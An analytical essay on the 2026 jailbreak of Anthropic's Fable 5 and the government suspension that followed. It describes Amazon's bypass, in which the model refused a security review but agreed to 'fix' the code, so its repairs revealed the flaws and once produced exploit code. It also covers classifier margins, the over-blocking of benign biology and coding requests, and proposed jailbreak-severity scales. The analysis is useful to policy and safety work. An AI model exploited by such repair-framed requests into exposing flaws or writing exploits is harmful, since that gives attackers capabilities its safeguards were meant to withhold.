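Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block access to the model's hacking abilities. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, Mythos could find several software flaws and link them into an attack without human help. It was also the first model to complete both test ranges AISI uses to measure hacking ability.

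Within two days, a researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. In the company's view, a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

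Anthropic defines a jailbreak more narrowly than usual. The company counts refusal training as one of its safeguards, so the researcher did get past one layer. But if the classifiers still blocked the dangerous answers, little harm could follow. 0DIN treats its count of 11 working jailbreaks as a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short.

Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) relies largely on unnamed sources for its account of the next 24 hours. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing an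 unspecified national security threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* pointed out that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The powers were poorly suited to the problem, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American citizen.

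Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from the report. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic about them.

### Four kinds of security request

After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
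|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
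| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some false positives occur |

Defenders regularly do some of the things in the top row, such as testing whether they can evade their own detection software. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders. Whether the work in the second row is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which the text alone isn't enough to determine.

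The blocked requests in the lower two rows make up the safety margin. Anthropic blocks them knowing that most are harmless, because a classifier that permits only requests that look clearly safe is harder to fool. For example, a classifier might score requests for danger from 0 to 100, with real harm beginning at 70, and a jailbreak might make any request look 20 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 up, the jailbreak gets answers to requests with true scores of up to almost 80, some of them harmful. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the jailbreak still works, but only on requests with true scores below 60, none of which are dangerous.

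Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected jailbreaks, and it chose to annoy some users rather than withhold the model's other abilities from everyone. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. A weaker Claude model still answered blocked requests, but security professionals were joking on launch day about how strict the safeguards were.

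A wide margin helps against a disguise that makes a harmful request look somewhat safer, but it helps much less when the request is of a kind that programmers routinely make and the classifier is supposed to allow.

### Finding flaws by fixing them

Amazon's researchers had found a request of that kind. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs revealed the flaws. The researchers also took several manual steps to turn the output into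 scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a test and a simple exploit can be nearly the same code. A good test of a security patch often has to try to trigger the flaw to confirm that the patch works.

The finding also falls into more than one of Anthropic's categories. Anthropic treats requests to repair flaws as benign, at least when the flaws are simple or known, and treats finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk dual use. But it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its description of the whole finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" therefore fits most of what Amazon reported, but is slightly too generous about the one exploit.

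Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the same flaws. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, so an attacker did not need to jailbreak Fable to get these results.

This is the best evidence that the danger was small, but the flaws in Amazon's test were either already public or planted, and an easy test can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The more important question is whether Fable, when asked for a repair, would also expose a subtle flaw that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that covers only what the technique was seen to do, and the company's announcement describes no trial of it on harder code.

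### Whether the order was justified

The administration treated Fable differently from its competitors because, an official told Axios, other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set and so were not national security threats. On this view, a narrow gap in the safeguards around Mythos-level abilities may be worse than a wide one around a weaker model. That would explain why Washington did not restrict GPT-5.5, even though CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April 2026.

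An official who had read Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 would also have had reason to doubt that Amazon's bypass was as far as anyone could get. According to the card, which CNAS cites, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, though Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak.

A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This complaint is more about Anthropic's conduct than about the jailbreak, and it has some merit. On Friday morning nobody could have been sure how far the technique extended, and Anthropic was asking officials to trust its own assessment just after releasing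 the most capable hacking model in the world.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that the government had not objected. The order also cut off defenders who were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases throughout the industry, because every company's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

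Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls that about 100 security professionals signed. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code in the same way. The signatories know what these tools can do and how much defenders use them, but they are a weaker source on the jailbreak itself because, according to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report.

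Politics may have affected the decision too. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed tensions. If so, the government's response does not reliably indicate how severe the jailbreak was.

### The patch and its cost

Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model less useful for defence. Defenders need an AI that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works. She thought the researchers' requests succeeded because they were defensive. A model that refuses such requests is worse at its most valuable security work, and attackers can use a foreign or downloadable model instead.

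Moussouris had seen something similar before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Anthropic's patch supports half of her argument. The technique could be blocked, since the company trained a classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, as she had predicted. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the additional false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much defenders lost.

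The fallback for blocked requests makes the patch look even stranger. When the new classifier stopped a request, Fable passed it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened, an attacker repeating Amazon's experiment could have got much the same result from it. The patch adds real protection only where Fable would find something that Opus 4.8 would miss. Guarding against such cases is sensible, but Amazon's report did not demonstrate one.

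Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued the order, so its approval of the old safeguards would be awkward for the government. But the wording is Anthropic's, and the company published no CAISI results with it. Even safeguards much stronger than a competitor's can fail against one technique.

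The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Moussouris wrote on 2 July that defenders were still being slowed, and that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers but not slowed them.

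### Letting harmless biology through

Anthropic's next large change to Fable's classifiers loosened them. At launch, they had blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic said its tests had shown that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the alternative to the broad block was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

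Requests about biology are hard to sort into safe and unsafe because beneficial research often involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can describe a project in the same terms a vaccine developer would use.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on the revised rules. On 7 August, it announced the change and reported that biology requests were switching to the weaker model about 85% less often.

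The 85% means little without a miss rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. It says only that it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions. The 85% also counts all switches, whether they were false positives or correct blocks. Still, the process is better suited to reducing false positives than moving a threshold, because new examples can teach a classifier to distinguish requests it used to score alike.

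Fable continued to pass requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has been building separate routes for professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives people who work in the life sciences access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute arose because there was no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could all agree on what Fable had written and still disagree about whether it was an emergency. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

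A jailbreak gets points on four axes, and the total determines its provisional level. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools, including other public models. Breadth is how many different targets and tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack once somebody has it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique, so one posted online earns full points and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential earns none.

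Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. On such a scale, adding points multiplies the risk. If each point stood for a threefold increase, two more points would make a jailbreak nine times as serious. But zero points would multiply the risk by one, not by zero, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score points for being famous and effortless. Anthropic therefore uses a separate rule: if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

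Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. A single output, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in widely used software, can justify raising it even if the technique that produced the output is narrow or unreliable.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

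Based on Anthropic's account of its own tests, Amazon's technique would also score zero or close to it on capability gain. The technique was so simple that it might have scored highly for ease and discoverability, but a zero on capability gain would have ended the scoring before those were considered. The government worried about what else the technique might get the model to produce, and a score based on demonstrated outputs would not have settled that question.

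Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak of Fable scores lower if a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. Attackers can then get the same help elsewhere, so the lower score correctly measures what the jailbreak adds. But every company's jailbreaks could receive falling scores while attackers as a whole became more dangerous. In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of two leading models, and anything those models can do now counts as already available.

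A technique is difficult to score when its finder keeps it secret. On 24 July 2026, someone claimed to have one that worked on all the leading models, but withheld the details. If the claim were true, the technique would rate highly for breadth, but zero for discoverability while it stayed secret. Nobody can rate the capability gain without seeing what the models produced. Five days later, FAR.AI reported that it had failed to break Fable 5, but that doesn't refute the claim, because a tester without the technique can't show that it fails.

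### Who decides the score

CNAS had published its own four-part scheme on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It overlaps a good deal with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests on which it works | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
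| Number of people who could obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it survives long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

The depth of a jailbreak, or how much of a task it lasts through, matters for a model like Fable. A jailbreak that works for one answer may give an attacker a fragment of code, while one that lasts through a long task may let the model carry out much of an intrusion. Anthropic's scale can reflect depth indirectly, through capability gain, but a reviewer could overlook it.

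The larger difference is over who should assess jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and match the response to the risk. Under that process, government testers could have run the comparison with weaker models themselves before anyone issued an order. In June the public had to rely on Anthropic's comparison, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

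Gleave makes a related complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, based on the experience of FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many developers before release. The companies listen to researchers who report jailbreaks, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A severity scale will not change this if companies score the jailbreaks of their own models. Two reviewers could also apply the same rules to the Amazon report and assign different severity levels, depending on how much hidden ability they assume.

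The industry took up the idea in the autumn. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

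The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both parties to the June report are members, which should make another such dispute between them less likely. The makers of Grok and Kimi are not members. The government, which ordered the suspension, also does not have to accept the members' scores.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. Security teams found that a high CVSS score was often a poor predictor of whether anyone would attack a flaw, and they had more high-scoring flaws than they could repair. They now also have EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC, a series of questions that helps a team decide how urgently to act. Jailbreak scores could have the same problem.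 Anthropic has said that it would start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class, but a developer can't tell from a medium score whether to take a week or a month, and an official can't tell from it when to step in.

### Reading a single case

The June dates give only a poor estimate of how long a safeguard like Fable's lasts. Amazon reported its bypass about two days after launch, and Anthropic announced the repair about 19 days after that. If the model had stayed online and attackers and defenders had continued at that pace, the safeguard would have been open to bypass for 19/(2 + 19), or about 90%, of the time. But Amazon may have started its work before the launch, and some of the 19 days were spent on negotiation, so neither number is a reliable measure of how long it takes to find or repair a bypass. The calculation also treats this bypass as equal to one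 that provides a working attack on a power grid.

The case is famous because the government intervened, so it can't show how often such bypasses occur. Anthropic and its partners may have found and fixed more serious jailbreaks without telling anyone, and criminals may have used others. Nobody has published evidence that an attacker exploited Amazon's technique during the three days Fable was available. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for this kind of misuse, but it would have trouble identifying an attacker who had only asked for a repair.

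The suspension shows that a minor jailbreak can have major consequences. Anthropic had designed its defence assuming that small breaches would occur and would not matter much. It may have been right about the danger, but hundreds of millions of people still lost access to the model. A company that plans to tolerate narrow jailbreaks therefore has to persuade officials in advance that it can tell them from broader ones.

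Whether Anthropic recognized this one correctly can still be tested. In June, Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Independent researchers could ask Fable 5, with its original safeguards, and several weaker models to repair the same difficult code containing unpublished flaws. If Fable's repairs exposed flaws that the other models missed, the government's alarm would look much more reasonable than it does on the evidence from known and planted flaws.
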